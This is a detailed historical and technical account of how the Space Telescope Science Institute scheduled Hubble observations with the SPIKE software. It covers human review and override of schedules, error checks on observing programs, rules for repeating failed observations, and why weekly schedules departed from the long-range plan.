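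Suppose it moves X to week 2. The schedule still has one conflict, but this one can be fixed. When the program picks Z, it moves Z to week 3, which is free, even though Z's suitability drops from 1 to 0.6. If it had picked X again instead, X might have gone back to week 1, and the program would have needed more steps to reach the same result.

The adopted starting rule avoids the problem. Y has only one possible week, so it goes first and takes week 1. X now has one week without a conflict and Z has two, so X goes next and takes week 2. Z gets week 3, which leaves no conflicts to repair.

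If a fourth unit, W, can also run only in week 1, it won't fit alongside Y. SPIKE keeps trying until it reaches its effort limit, then drops one of them. If Y belongs to a high-priority program and W to a supplemental one, and they are otherwise equal, SPIKE drops W. If both have high priority, none of SPIKE's three criteria distinguishes them, and the choice is arbitrary unless a person makes it.

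The last step, filling gaps, matters when the program reaches its effort limit too early. For example, if it stopped with X and Y in week 1 and Z in week 3, and then removed X, week 2 would be empty and this step would put X there.

W's situation was normal for Hubble because STScI deliberately oversubscribed the telescope by about 30 percent. The developers knew before each run that no schedule could hold everything. If observers ask for 130 hours and the telescope has 100, at least 30 hours, or 23 percent of the request, have to be left out. Step 5 therefore determined what happened to a large share of the pool.

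### How well it performed

Johnston's team chose the rules for the starting schedule by experiment. They tried over a thousand combinations of ways to select a unit and a week, and ran them repeatedly on sample problems.

Miller and Johnston report that in system tests, SPIKE could create a schedule of 1,000 units, or about 5,000 exposures, in less than an hour on a Texas Instruments workstation. The tests used nearly all the observing programs STScI had at the time, but 1,000 units is well below the 2,000 to 6,000 expected in a full year. STScI had not yet used the neural network or the repair scheduler in operations. The software was fast enough to try many schedules and compare them, though this speed doesn't indicate how close those schedules were to the best possible one.

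The clearest comparison of schedule quality comes from another satellite, the Extreme Ultraviolet Explorer (EUVE). Johnston reports that SPIKE's repair methods produced 20 more days of observing time in a year (over 5 percent of the year) than the best method that built the schedule step by step.

The gain may not be as large for Hubble. EUVE observed each target for two or three days, while Hubble's observations typically took 15 to 40 minutes. Long observations are harder to fit into a schedule, and a badly placed one can waste a day or more, so rearranging them may save more time. The comparison also comes from SPIKE's developers, and Johnston gives only the result.

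Other observatories also adopted the search program. Because EUVE's observations were long, SPIKE could schedule a whole year without a separate weekly stage. For ASTRO-D and XTE, the developers used the same search method for both the long-range plan and the detailed weekly schedules. A final program looked for small gaps and lengthened nearby observations to fill them.

According to Miller, STScI and others had adapted SPIKE to about a dozen other observatories by 1994. Several of these versions were only prototypes to test the idea, but EUVE and ASTRO-D (renamed ASCA after launch) were using SPIKE in flight. In *Observation scheduling tools for Subaru Telescope*, Sasaki, Kosugi and colleagues (2004) described a modified SPIKE as the scheduling engine of a large Japanese telescope in Hawaii. They had added functions for arranging a target together with its calibrations and for choosing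 standard stars from a list.

### Where a person might choose differently

Minton and colleagues mention that human schedulers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also planned for robotic spacecraft by repairing flawed schedules. They suggest that people may find it relatively easy to understand how a repair program reached its result. But SPIKE applied the same rules to every case, and a planner who knew more about an observation could have good reasons to depart from them.

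One of these rules concerned the weight of each conflict. Users could give some constraints more weight than others so that SPIKE would repair violations of those first. Johnston says that in practice they had given all constraints the same weight, so an overfull week counted the same as two visits to a variable star that were too close together. A planner might fix the visits first, because bad spacing could ruin the experiment, while the weekly scheduler could perhaps still find room in the full week.

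The search also put avoiding conflicts ahead of satisfying preferences. As Minton and colleagues describe the Hubble scheduler, it compared weeks by counting only violations of strict constraints, and used preferences only to break ties. It would move a unit from an excellent week with one conflict to a barely acceptable week with none, where a planner might prefer to keep the excellent week and move the conflicting unit. The search also couldn't ask the astronomer to relax a condition.

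The rule for removing units probably mattered most, because oversubscription meant that some units always had to be removed. If two units have the same priority, the rule favors removing the one with more conflicts, since that clears up more of the schedule. But that unit may be the last of four visits to a star, and without it the first three may be worth much less. Sponsler and Johnston had proposed giving credit for partly completed groups when planners rescheduled units, but the removal rule Johnston describes gives none. He called this technique "rather simple" and said that the final phase of the search had been "little studied".

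Planners could protect such a visit by locking it in place before the search began, but only if they noticed that it needed protecting.

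## How could planners inspect and override SPIKE's schedule?

Planners could look for such cases on SPIKE's timeline display, which plotted each scheduling unit's suitability against time. They could also commit units to weeks from the same display. Miller's team had both uses in mind before launch. In the Rash and Hughes volume, they wrote that they wanted SPIKE's basic tools to show planners how constraints interacted and what the trade-offs were. They also wanted developers to be able to build automated schedulers on the same tools planners used.

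### What a planner saw

Graphs for different units were stacked in the window, with time running from left to right. A line under each graph marked the unit's week once it had been assigned. On the graph itself, a solid line traced the original suitability function and a shaded area showed the current one, so a planner could tell whether a month was closed because of the Sun or because of an earlier scheduling decision. In the earlier eight-week example, fixing A in week 5 would shrink B's shaded area to weeks 7 and 8, while the solid line would still cover the weeks that B had lost.

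Planners could see the reasons for a unit's suitability in a second window. Miller and Johnston printed a sample screen with about a dozen units over six months in the upper window. The lower window enlarged one exposure and plotted its constraints separately, including the exclusion zones around the Sun and Moon and the view of the target from Hubble's orbit. A text panel described the target and the constraints. Planners could click on the time scale to zoom in or out, or on a constraint to see its type, its settings and the observations it affected.

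Planners needed the separate plots because SPIKE multiplies suitabilities, and the product alone doesn't show which constraint caused a 0. Suppose the Sun rules out a target from January to March, and the astronomer has asked for a slit angle that is available only in February. Each constraint leaves part of the year open, but the product is 0 all year, so the observation is impossible. With the two constraints plotted side by side, a planner could see that a different slit angle might solve the problem.

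In the telescope's fourth year, Miller also described an explanation facility that helped users understand why an observation could not be scheduled, so that they could modify its constraints. He gave no sample explanation, so it isn't clear how much users still had to work out themselves. In the slit example, somebody still had to ask the astronomer whether the angle was essential. SPIKE could also produce its analysis as printed plots or text reports, and STScI was preparing to give astronomers essentially the same tools as its own staff. Astronomers could then see how a slit angle would affect their observing dates while they were still choosing the angle.

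Planners could run a separate check for exposures that no schedule could accommodate, such as when A had to precede B, B had to precede C, and C had to precede A. This check and the explanation facility mattered because nobody could easily inspect a whole plan by eye. At a dozen units per window, the 1,000-unit schedule from SPIKE's system tests would have filled more than 80 windows. The timeline display showed which units had become unschedulable because of other commitments, so a planner could start with those. It did not flag a unit whose week was legal but poor for reasons that nobody had entered as a constraint.

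### Committing units by hand

A planner scheduled a unit manually by committing it to a week. SPIKE then set the unit's suitability to 0 outside that week but kept any stricter limits within it. For example, if the Sun ruled out Monday to Wednesday, the unit could start only from Thursday onward. The unit had to start during its assigned week but could finish in the next one.

In the 1988 design, a planner could commit a unit to a week only if its suitability was above 0 at some point in that week, so planners could override preferences but not strict constraints. They could choose a week rated 0.3 over one rated 1, perhaps to leave the better week free for something else. To use a week rated 0 throughout, they first had to get the constraint or the observing program changed.

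The automated tools made commitments in the same way. Miller's team wrote that their prototype rule-based scheduler essentially replaced a person making commitments through the window interface. When a high-priority exposure was also the most tightly constrained, for example, one rule committed it to its most suitable week, as a planner could have done with a mouse.

The greedy strategies only placed units that had no week yet, so they left a planner's earlier commitments where they were. Those commitments still used up time in their weeks and narrowed the choices for linked units. A planner could place ten difficult units by hand and let the software fit the rest around them.

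Planners could also try out a decision without losing the existing plan. SPIKE let them open a second, independent plan and make different commitments there, such as placing a unit in May instead of March. They could then compare which other units each choice had made impossible. Another tool, the Lisp Object State Saver, stored a partial schedule in a text file so a planner could return to it later.

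### Scheduling part of the pool first

Planners could influence a greedy run by limiting it to a chosen set of units, called a focus set. They defined the set by listing its members or by giving a rule, such as including all units with few possible times. When they ran the strategy again on the remaining units, those units had to fit into the time that was left.

Sponsler and Johnston describe a subsystem, Constraint Cascading Over Planning Sessions (CCOPS), that divided the pool in a more lasting way. If SPIKE loaded every program at once, it might have about 15,000 activities in memory, and a crash could destroy a lot of work. With CCOPS, a planner could divide the programs into groups and schedule one group at a time. The system recorded each group's commitments and passed on how much observing time and other resources they had used.

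This information passed only from the first group to the second. Suppose a week has 100 hours available and the first group uses 60. CCOPS would leave 40 hours for the second group, but the first group's plan would not show how many of those the second had used. If a planner later added 10 hours to the first group, the week could become overfull without any warning in that plan. Sponsler and Johnston therefore said that users had to finish scheduling the first group before starting the second, and should follow the same order when rescheduling.

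They expected STScI to divide the pool at least by priority, with high-priority programs first. A planner who divided it further would also decide which programs got first choice of the available weeks.

### Locking units and forcing them onto the schedule

The repair scheduler that STScI had adopted by late 1991 worked by moving units around, so planners needed a way to keep some of them fixed. Johnston describes a tool that let users lock one unit or a set of units. Later searches and repairs would leave locked units in place until a user unlocked them.

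A lock can make the rest of the schedule worse. In the earlier three-unit example, Y can run only in week 1. If a planner locks X in that week, Y can't be scheduled, however long the search runs. Running the search with and without the lock would show how much the lock worsens the schedule.

When an observation had to go into a week that was already full or held conflicting units, planners could use a different tool, which Johnston calls conflict-cause analysis. They forced the observation onto the schedule, and SPIKE displayed the constraints that the observation violated and the other units involved. The planner could then remove the conflicting units one at a time or all at once, which returned them to the pool of unscheduled units.

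Suppose the example schedule has Y in week 1, X in week 2 and Z in week 3. Z's suitability is only 0.6 in week 3 but 1 in week 2, so a planner forces it into week 2. SPIKE would report that the week was overfull and that X was the other unit in it. If the planner removes X, the schedule loses an observation, because X's only other possible week is week 1, which Y already occupies. Z's suitability rises by 0.4, but the schedule's total suitability falls from 2.6 to 2.

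This tool gave planners more freedom than the 1988 rule for manual commitments. They could create a conflict on purpose, look at its causes and then decide which unit to remove from the plan. If a forced observation violated a physical constraint such as Sun avoidance, it remained impossible, and removing other units would not help.

Johnston thought rescheduling most often meant adding a particular observation and disrupting at least some of those already scheduled. STScI had to do something similar when unexpected events occurred in the sky, and he reports that staff had several times used SPIKE and the other ground systems to schedule urgent observations in as little as a few days. One of these observing programs photographed a large storm on Saturn in December 1990. He doesn't say which observations it displaced or how planners chose them.

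### Measuring priority and disruption

Conflict-cause analysis showed a planner the immediate conflicts, but moving the conflicting units could disturb others. Sponsler and Johnston had proposed two measures to help with rescheduling. One ranked the units that had lost their places, and the other estimated how much of the existing schedule would have to change to fit a unit into a given week.

The first measure, rescheduling priority, can be written as

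rescheduling priority = g × p × d × r × f

Here g is the fraction of the unit's linked group that is scheduled, d reflects the program's priority, and r is 1/N after N rejections by SPSS, with the cutoff at three rejections.

The rating p applies the idea behind g to the whole observing program. If 8 of a program's 10 activities are on the schedule, p is 0.8. Sponsler and Johnston thought the scientific case for completing a program might be even stronger than for completing a linked group. The last rating, f, is 0 if the linked observations have already run or will run too soon to be moved, and no suitable week remains as a result.

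Suppose two high-priority units have lost their places in the schedule but can still be rescheduled. For the first, three of the four units in its group and 80 percent of its program are scheduled, and SPSS has rejected it once. Its priority is 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.6. For the second, half of its group and 90 percent of its program are scheduled, and SPSS has rejected it twice. Its priority is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.225, so the first unit takes precedence.

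The formula is less helpful for a unit with no links to others. Once such a unit loses its place, the scheduled share of its one-unit group is 0, so its priority would also be 0. Sponsler and Johnston define g for partly scheduled groups and don't explain how to handle a unit on its own. A planner would have needed another rule for these units.

The second measure, disruptivity, depends on both the unit and the week. In the method they tested, it equals 1 if placing the unit there leaves any unit impossible to schedule. Otherwise, it is the proportion of activities that have to move. SPIKE could convert this into a suitability:

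suitability based on disruptivity = 1 − disruptivity

If putting a unit into week 20 moves 3 of the schedule's 30 activities and every activity still has a place, the disruptivity is 0.1 and the resulting suitability is 0.9. In the earlier example, forcing Z into week 2 leaves X without a week, so the disruptivity is 1 and the suitability is 0.

Sponsler and Johnston's general definition also includes any loss in the schedule's overall suitability, but their test formula does not. It counts a unit that moves by one week the same as one that moves by six months or from an excellent week to a barely acceptable one, though an astronomer might see those moves very differently.

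Two prototype methods searched for a new week for a unit. Both first froze the part of the schedule that was too close to change. The suggested boundary was about a month ahead, since planners would not normally want to alter next week's schedule. Both methods also ruled out the unit's old week and started from the existing commitments in later weeks.

The faster method ran SPIKE's neural network once and accepted the solution it reached. The slower one tried the unit in every remaining week, ran the network each time, and chose the week that caused the least disruption. If two weeks tied, it took the earlier one.

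Sponsler and Johnston ran each method 50 times on an invented problem with 30 units, in linked groups of three, and 60 time periods. Average disruptivity was 0.139 for the fast method and 0.038 for the slow one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.197, so the slow method's advantage could be very small or fairly large. They considered the improvement marginal given the extra computation.

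The average may understate how disruptive the fast method can be. Its standard deviation was 0.318, more than twice its mean, which suggests that most trials caused little disruption and a few caused a great deal. According to Sponsler and Johnston, the fast method should do well when there is a legal week close to the original one. Otherwise, it accepts any legal arrangement, no matter how many units have to move. Planners would most want to look for a better option in those cases. However, the test used only one scheduling problem, and the researchers called for more tests on varied ones.

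They also proposed adding the disruption estimate to SPIKE as another constraint. Planners would have seen it on the timeline alongside Sun avoidance and guide stars, with low values in the weeks where rescheduling would disturb many other observations. It would have guided the automated search and helped planners choose a week themselves. The proposal was based on a prototype, and in late 1991 Johnston wrote that his team had made only a limited study of how to reschedule with minimal changes and that much work remained.

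### How planners used SPIKE at first

In the early months of operations, planners made most of the scheduling decisions themselves. Hubble's first phase in orbit, which ended in November 1990, tested the basic capabilities of the telescope and its instruments. Planners first used SPIKE operationally in the next phase, Cycle 0, which STScI expected to end in the summer of 1991. Cycle 0 combined further tests, called Science Verification, with observations for astronomers who had guaranteed time on the telescope.

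NASA set the timeline for the verification observations. STScI's Science Planning Branch used SPIKE to check that timeline and to schedule guaranteed-time observations in weeks that had room for them. SPIKE and Transformation also exposed faults in the observing programs.

According to Miller and Johnston, planners scheduled the guaranteed-time programs mostly by hand, displaying individual programs on the timeline and choosing times of high suitability for the observations. STScI planned to start using the neural network and the first repair scheduler in Cycle 1.

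SPIKE calculated which weeks were possible for an observation and how good they were, and a planner picked one. The planner could take account of something the astronomer had said on the telephone, for example, without having to express it as a number. In most cases there was no machine-made schedule to override, so it would be misleading to call these choices overrides.

By late 1991, STScI could generate a full schedule automatically, but planners had little opportunity to review one because SPIKE had produced only one true long-term schedule. When planners picked observations for two months ahead, they had fewer to inspect than in a year's plan, but they couldn't compare the demands of those observations with those of programs that weren't ready yet. An observation might look ideal for March only because a more urgent one wasn't in the pool yet.

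Johnston expected the pool to be large enough for normal long-range planning by the spring of 1992. Even then, the process he describes let planners lock units before a run, compare the results of several runs, and force in an observation afterward, rather than only approve a finished schedule. Under the 1988 plan for operations, planners would also keep revising a schedule until it was suitable. Miller and Johnston considered the long-range plan complete when every high-priority unit had a week and there were enough supplemental units to exceed capacity by about 20 percent, but a plan could meet that standard and still contain choices that a planner would want to change.

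These papers explain what planners could do with SPIKE, but not how often planners changed an automated schedule or whether their changes improved it. The single long-term schedule would have been the best early test of human review, but Johnston doesn't say what planners changed in it.

Planners could also miss errors in SPIKE's inputs, because they judged an observation's possible weeks from the same suitability functions that the search used. If somebody had entered the wrong roll limit, both the software and a planner looking at the graph could choose the same unsuitable week. To notice the error, the planner needed information from outside SPIKE, such as the astronomer's account of the observation or a rejection from SPSS. Sponsler and Johnston describe SPSS's explanations for rejecting a unit as rudimentary, on the level of "instrument X unavailable", so the planner still had to work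 out what had gone wrong in the long-range plan.

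## Which faults in observing programs were found before flight, and which were missed?

Software found many of the observing-program faults that STScI staff describe, but people usually had to repair them. In Hubble's first years, the software astronomers used could find a misspelled filter name, and STScI's own systems could find an exposure too long for an orbit. A program with the wrong star's coordinates could still pass all these checks.

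### Errors in the submitted file

Astronomers ran the first check themselves, with a part of the submission software called Validation. According to Miller, they could log in to a computer at STScI to use it, or download it and run it on their own machines. They could then correct the file before sending it.

Validation mostly checked how an astronomer had filled in the file. An astronomer might, for example, request two exposures at least 30 days apart and, elsewhere in the file, require both to run within the same 20 days. Each entry would be valid on its own, but no schedule could satisfy both. STScI typically discovered such contradictions only after receiving the file.

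### What Transformation and SPIKE exposed

According to Miller and Johnston, Transformation and SPIKE were the first systems in the process that could detect planning and scheduling problems, and they found a number of them during Cycle 0. Often the astronomer had accidentally made inconsistent requests. The systems found other problems because they calculated instrument overheads and viewing times accurately. Miller and Johnston don't give a count or describe any individual program.

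Overheads are the time Hubble spends on an observation without collecting light for it. Gerb lists opening the shutter, moving a filter into place, reading out the data and returning the instrument to its original state. Hubble also must find its guide stars again each time the Earth blocks the view. An astronomer who added up only the exposure times could easily request more than would fit in an orbit.

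Transformation repaired some of these faults automatically. If a group of exposures was too long for the target's viewing time, it split the group. If a single exposure was still too long, it replaced the exposure with two of about half the length and recalculated the overheads. If those didn't fit either, it tried three, and so on.

For example, suppose a target is visible for 40 minutes per orbit and an astronomer wants a 100-minute exposure, with 5 minutes of overhead for each part. Two parts would take 55 minutes each, which is too long, but three would fit. If the instrument accepts only whole minutes, Transformation could use exposures of 34, 33 and 33 minutes, and the longest would take 39 minutes with overhead.

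When no reasonable division worked, Transformation listed the observation in a diagnostic file, along with others that would be difficult to schedule or command, or that violated one of Hubble's constraints. Staff could override Transformation by editing the file that recorded how it had ordered and grouped the exposures, then running Transformation again with the edited file. They could also edit the instructions it had produced for the scheduling database.

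Staff then examined the program in SPIKE. If an observation had no possible date, they could relax a constraint or, as Miller adds, choose another way to carry out the observation.

These repairs could affect the science differently. In the example of the two exposures, reducing the minimum gap from 30 days to 15 would make the program possible, but the astronomer had to judge whether 15 days was long enough for the star to change. Regrouping the same exposures might solve a problem without changing what the astronomer had asked for.

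### Guide stars, bright targets and technical review

A program could be consistent and fit into its orbits but have no usable guide stars. Transformation therefore requested guide stars for each set of exposures that could share a pair. The Guide Star Selection System searched for them, and SPIKE used the result to determine whether the observation could be scheduled. Today, STScI assigns plan windows only after finding any guide stars the program needs.

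Several of Hubble's ultraviolet detectors count individual photons, and too many can damage them, so an overlooked bright target could harm the telescope as well as waste an orbit. Strolger, Rest and colleagues (2020) say in *Recommendations for optimizing rapid ultraviolet HST observations of gravitational wave optical counterparts* that observations with these detectors have to go through bright-object checks. At the time, STScI did not offer the detectors for observations that had to start within 48 hours of a request.

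STScI staff also review whether each accepted program is technically feasible. They can't do this fully when the committee chooses programs, because the first proposal contains only enough detail to judge the science and estimate the telescope time. STScI's *Phase 2 Proposal Instructions* require the complete details after acceptance for the full review. STScI's *Proposal Scheduling* therefore warns astronomers that an accepted observation may turn out to be infeasible or extremely difficult. Observations that must happen at a particular time are especially at risk.

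If the review finds that an observation is possible but unusually likely to fail, STScI tells the principal investigator, the astronomer who leads the program, before going ahead. Other observations need several rounds of changes. Reid (2025), in *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb*, gives the example of observations that produce too much data, a problem that planners and astronomers have to resolve before scheduling them.

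### Giving astronomers the same tools

Transformation and SPIKE found faults only after the astronomer had submitted the program and might have to revise it. Miller and Johnston wanted to build these checks into the submission software so that astronomers would get immediate feedback and program changes would cause fewer delays.

In 1995, STScI used RPS2, the second version of its Remote Proposal Submission software, to give observers some of the more advanced tools that only its staff had used before, according to Douglas in *RPS2 Proposal Submission Software*.

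STScI also switched from awarding spacecraft time to awarding whole orbits, as McGrath, Durkin and colleagues (1994) describe in *Observing with HST III*. An astronomer awarded five orbits now needed to know whether the exposures and all their overheads would fit in them. RPS2 helped by drawing a timeline of each orbit.

The *Remote Proposal Submission 2 User's Manual* by Peterson and Younger (1999) describes three checks:

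1. The syntax check looked for illegal or missing entries. Most observers found errors at this stage when they first processed a program.
2. The feasibility check ran Transformation, which calculated the overheads and showed how the exposures would fill each orbit.
3. The schedulability check ran part of SPIKE, which calculated when the observation's constraints could all be satisfied during the coming cycle.

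RPS2 displayed each problem as a short message that the astronomer could click for a longer explanation. The schedulability report plotted the constraints separately, much as SPIKE's own display did for planners. If the requested angle conflicted with the Sun limit, by then 50 degrees, the astronomer could ask for another angle and run the check again.

A program with one target and one visit took about ten minutes to process the first time, and large programs could take more than half an hour. This was still much more convenient than sending a program to Baltimore to find out whether it would work.

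STScI also tried to prevent mistakes as astronomers typed. *Observing with HST II*, by Krueger, Roman and Asson, describes a graphical editor they added to RPS2 for the sixth observing cycle, with forms and tables that checked the syntax of each entry immediately. They write that RPS2 had significantly improved program development in the previous cycle. They were STScI staff describing their own system, so their account is better evidence of what RPS2 could do than of how many faults it prevented.

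### What the new checks left for staff

RPS2 lacked some capabilities of the software at STScI. It might show that a visit was possible on a date when it wasn't, or that a date was closed when it was open. Peterson and Younger point out that it couldn't check guide stars, so STScI still had to find those problems after submission. The orbit timeline was also only a model, so exposures that fit into one orbit on the timeline might have to be spread over several if the real orbits crossed the South Atlantic Anomaly.

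Staff also had to deal with errors that RPS2 had found but the astronomer hadn't fixed. If an astronomer submitted a program with known errors, RPS2 displayed a red warning but still allowed the submission. It flagged the program for the program coordinator, who would not accept it for scheduling until they had discussed the errors with the astronomer. This allowed for cases where the fault was in RPS2 and the observation was fine.

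STScI's *Astronomer’s Proposal Tools (APT) Concept of Operations* (2000) sets out a stricter rule for the next system, the Astronomer's Proposal Tool (APT). Astronomers would have to run a program called the Global Checker successfully before they could submit. It would look for inconsistencies, such as a target that no exposure used, and test feasibility and scheduling, this time including guide stars. It would also check for bright objects where an instrument's safety was at stake.

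The plan also included a display that overlaid an instrument's field of view on an image of the sky. An astronomer could use it to center the target and choose a roll angle. The display made it easier to notice errors that a syntax check would miss, such as valid coordinates that pointed to an empty patch of sky.

*APT, The Phase I Tool for HST Cycle 12* (Blacker, Berch and colleagues, 2003) presents APT as the new interface for both the first proposal and the detailed observing program. The change seems to have been gradual, since STScI's *Phase 2 Proposal Instructions* for the same cycle still explain how to fill out the RPS2 template.

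Astronomers using APT still need to talk to staff, particularly about urgent observations. If an astronomer wants a second look at a new explosion about 12 hours after the first, Strolger and colleagues recommend writing this in a comment box, with a tolerance such as 3 hours either way, instead of entering a formal timing constraint. The comment gives schedulers information about the timing's flexibility that the formal constraint lacks, but a person has to read it.

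### The last checks before flight

According to Strolger and colleagues, between six and four days before a weekly schedule starts, a system called PASS (the Payload Operations Control Center Analysis Support System) adds spacecraft commands to the finished science schedule and generates the command loads. Staff at Goddard then verify the loads and prepare them for transmission to Hubble.

This check covers the commands and comes when there is little time to redesign an observation. It is unlikely to reveal a mistake in the astronomer's request. If the astronomer entered the wrong coordinates, a correct command load will still point Hubble at the wrong place.

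Neither Strolger and colleagues nor STScI's *How Is HST Scheduled?* gives an example of a fault that Goddard caught at this stage. Taylor, Chance and colleagues write in *The Planning and Scheduling of HST* (2002) that improvements since launch had resulted in "exceptionally clean command loads". Few errors may therefore have reached Goddard by then, but Taylor's team worked at STScI and gave no error counts.

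### What failed in flight

Reid writes that a few percent of observations can fail despite all this preparation. He is discussing both Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope and doesn't break down the failures by cause. He also mentions about 10,000 observations per cycle. At a 3 percent failure rate, 300 of those would fail.

Failure to lock onto guide stars is a common cause of lost Hubble observations. SpaceRef's *NASA Hubble Space Telescope Daily Report #5107* (2010) records one such failure on May 28 of that year, when one of Hubble's guidance sensors reached the limit of its search area. The failure affected two observations with Wide Field Camera 3. Three days later, another guide-star acquisition ended in a backup mode, and the report lists observations with four instruments as possibly affected.

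The word "possibly" is needed because Hubble can take an exposure without perfect guiding, and someone then has to look at the data. SpaceRef's *NASA Hubble Space Telescope Daily Report #5102* (2010) describes another locking problem, a week earlier, that might have affected one program's observation. The same report lists all 24 scheduled acquisitions as successful, so a high success rate for acquisitions doesn't guarantee that every observation was usable.

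STScI usually identifies a spacecraft or instrument failure right away. According to STScI's *Proposal Implementation*, a smaller share of failures have no clear cause and may not show up in the institute's data quality reviews. The astronomer may be the first to notice these.

The astronomer then files a Hubble Observation Problem Report, usually within 90 days of the failure. The astronomer has to explain what happened, how it affected the data and how many orbits need repeating. According to STScI's *Hubble Observation Problem Reporting*, the report goes to an analyst, the program coordinator and the program's contact scientist, and STScI investigates before deciding. The principal investigator should get an answer within a month.

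### When the review board grants a repeat

The Telescope Time Review Board considers these requests. Its members are STScI staff from the groups that schedule the telescope and support its observers. The board makes a recommendation, and the head of the Hubble Science Policies Group approves or modifies it. STScI's *Telescope Time Review Board* sets out the usual decisions:

| What happened | Usual decision |
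|---|---|
| A spacecraft or instrument anomaly ruined a whole visit, and the program did not cause it | STScI repeats the visit automatically |
| STScI made the error | The board grants a repeat |
| The observer made the error, including wrong coordinates or a target too bright for the detector | No repeat |
| Only some orbits of a visit failed | STScI repeats only those orbits |
| The observer had accepted an unusually high risk of failure | No repeat |
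| The observation was a snapshot, a short observation used to fill a gap | No repeat |
| The program was already at least 90 percent complete | No repeat, unless the observer shows that the missing data are essential |

The 90 percent rule depends on when a failure happens as well as how much data is lost, because STScI normally counts only orbits that have already succeeded, even if the rest are on the schedule. If a 20-orbit program loses 2 orbits after the other 18 have succeeded, it is 90 percent complete and normally doesn't get a repeat. If the same 2 orbits fail after only 5 have succeeded, the program is 25 percent complete and the rule doesn't apply.

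An observer can sometimes justify repeating a whole visit after losing only part of it. For example, when a planet passes in front of its star, observations of the second half of the passage may be useless without those of the first. But if the full repeat takes four or more orbits, the board allows it only once.

When the board grants a repeat, STScI generally releases the original data to the public immediately. The reasoning is that a repeat is needed only if the original data aren't good enough for the proposed science, in which case the team doesn't need exclusive access to them. This gives astronomers less reason to report a failure when they have usable data and merely want better data.

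STScI promises to look for observers' errors on a best-effort basis, but the principal investigator remains responsible for them. If a program coordinator overlooks wrong coordinates in an astronomer's file, the astronomer normally still loses the observation. The same applies if an astronomer asks for a change less than four weeks before the plan window opens and the observation fails because STScI couldn't make the change in time.

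### Which failures could a reviewer have prevented?

A person reviewing a schedule could notice an unsuitable date, or two linked visits that were too close together. Software had usually checked for many such faults by the time a visit reached the weekly schedule. Wrong coordinates were harder to spot because the schedule could still look normal. The telescope would point at the wrong object, even though that position was far enough from the Sun, guide stars were available and the exposures fit into the orbit.

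To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the program with something outside the schedule, such as a star catalog or an image of the sky. STScI makes the principal investigator responsible for that comparison. Astronomers chart the target's position in APT and check the chart themselves. For moving targets, STScI makes the charts because APT can't. STScI says that charts of very bright targets can be difficult to evaluate.

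A star's own motion can cause the same problem. If a star moves one arcsecond a year and the astronomer uses an uncorrected position from 20 years ago, Hubble will point 20 arcseconds away from the star, far more than the width of a spectrograph's slit. STScI asks for the date of the coordinates and the star's rate of motion so it can correct the position, but a reviewer would need an independent source to check those numbers.

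Observers could also attach the wrong target to an exposure. RPS2 displayed each exposure's target only as a number from the program's target list, and Peterson and Younger advised observers with several targets to check that each exposure had the right one. The software could confirm that a target number was on the list, but only someone who knew the exposure's purpose could tell whether it was the right target.

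Before flight, staff can check that a suitable pair of guide stars is available, but they can't be certain that the sensors will lock onto it. If the lock fails, they can't rescue the observation. Reid explains that Hubble continues with its planned schedule and turns to the next target in the following orbit.

An equipment failure can also make a sound program impossible. In January 2007, Hubble's Advanced Camera for Surveys stopped working a day after the deadline for new proposals. According to Space.com's *Managing Hubble Science*, about 500 of the more than 700 proposals became obsolete, and astronomers had two weeks to revise them.

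The failure also affected programs that STScI had already accepted. ANGST, a survey of nearby galaxies, lost about two-thirds of its orbits. Its astronomers appealed to the Telescope Time Review Board, which reduced the survey's scope and restored roughly half of the lost orbits. The astronomers later asked for 25 more orbits to finish their main scientific goals with Hubble's older Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2.

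## Why did weekly schedules depart from the long-range plan, and how was this fixed?

The loss of the Advanced Camera for Surveys forced astronomers to revise programs that STScI had already accepted. Such revisions had disrupted the long-range plan since Hubble's launch. During the first four observing cycles, SPIKE assigned each scheduling unit to one week, and many units did not run in that week. STScI tried planning more observations for each week than would fit, which kept the telescope busy but made the plan even less reliable. In 1994, it began giving most units a range of weeks instead.

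### One week for each unit

Under the first design, planners sent SPSS each week's list of units several months ahead. Miller and Johnston expected SPSS to return mostly supplemental units, although they thought planners would also have to reschedule some high-priority ones.

According to Miller, when a unit couldn't run in its chosen week, it left a gap in the schedule that staff had to do extra work to fill. The unit also needed a new week, and any units linked to it might have to move as well. In the earlier eight-week example, A was in week 5 and B, which must follow two to three weeks later, was in week 7. If A slips to week 6, B has to move to week 8, even though nothing was wrong with B.

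Miller gives two reasons why units missed their weeks. One is that weekly scheduling used more information than long-range planning, so it could expose problems that didn't show up in a coarser plan. He doesn't say how many problems it exposed, or whether SPSS or the weekly schedulers detected them.

Giuliano explains that a week could also have the right number of hours but the wrong mixture of observations. Suppose a week has 100 hours of observing time, 60 of them in orbits interrupted by the South Atlantic Anomaly. SPIKE has filled the week with exactly 100 hours of observations, but 50 hours of these need uninterrupted orbits. Only 40 of those 50 hours fit, so the other 10 have to move to another week, and 10 hours in the interrupted orbits stay empty unless someone finds a suitable replacement.

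### Programs kept changing

Miller considered changes to observing programs the more important reason. STScI had expected astronomers to change about 10 percent of programs after submitting them. According to Johnston, the actual rate in the first 18 months was close to 100 percent. He doesn't define a change, so a program with one altered exposure may count the same as a completely redesigned one.

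The flaw in Hubble's main mirror caused some of these changes, but Johnston reports that nearly every instrument also behaved unexpectedly, and each surprise led to more revisions.

The changes continued after astronauts corrected the mirror's effects in late 1993. Giuliano wrote in 1998 that astronomers still reworked most programs, because of other observations or because they had learned more about what Hubble could do. The telescope changed too. For example, the motors that turned its solar panels wore out, and the time needed to lock onto a target fell. When STScI adjusted its operating rules to match, a previously legal date might become illegal.

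The software made each change laborious because its developers had assumed that most programs would stay as submitted. A program could contain hundreds of exposures, all at different stages of preparation. Suppose a program has 60 scheduling units. Hubble has already observed 20, another 10 are in weekly schedules under construction, and the astronomer wants a different filter for the last 30. Staff could take the whole program back to the start of the process and risk wasting the work they had done on it, or they could create a new program for the 30 changed units and keep track of which parts of the old one were still active. Johnston writes that the constant changes put great stress on both the software and its operators.

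By 1994, STScI was cutting the time between preparing and executing a program by about half, which left less time for changes. It was also redesigning its software so that staff could process a change to one unit or target without reprocessing the rest. The next version of the submission software would let astronomers specify how an observation should expand or shrink to fit the time available.

Johnston advised developers of similar systems to expect change from the start. He thought this would cost more initially but make operations significantly cheaper. These measures reduced the work that a change caused, but a late change could still remove an observation from a week's schedule when no replacement was ready.

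### Why a full week and a stable plan conflicted

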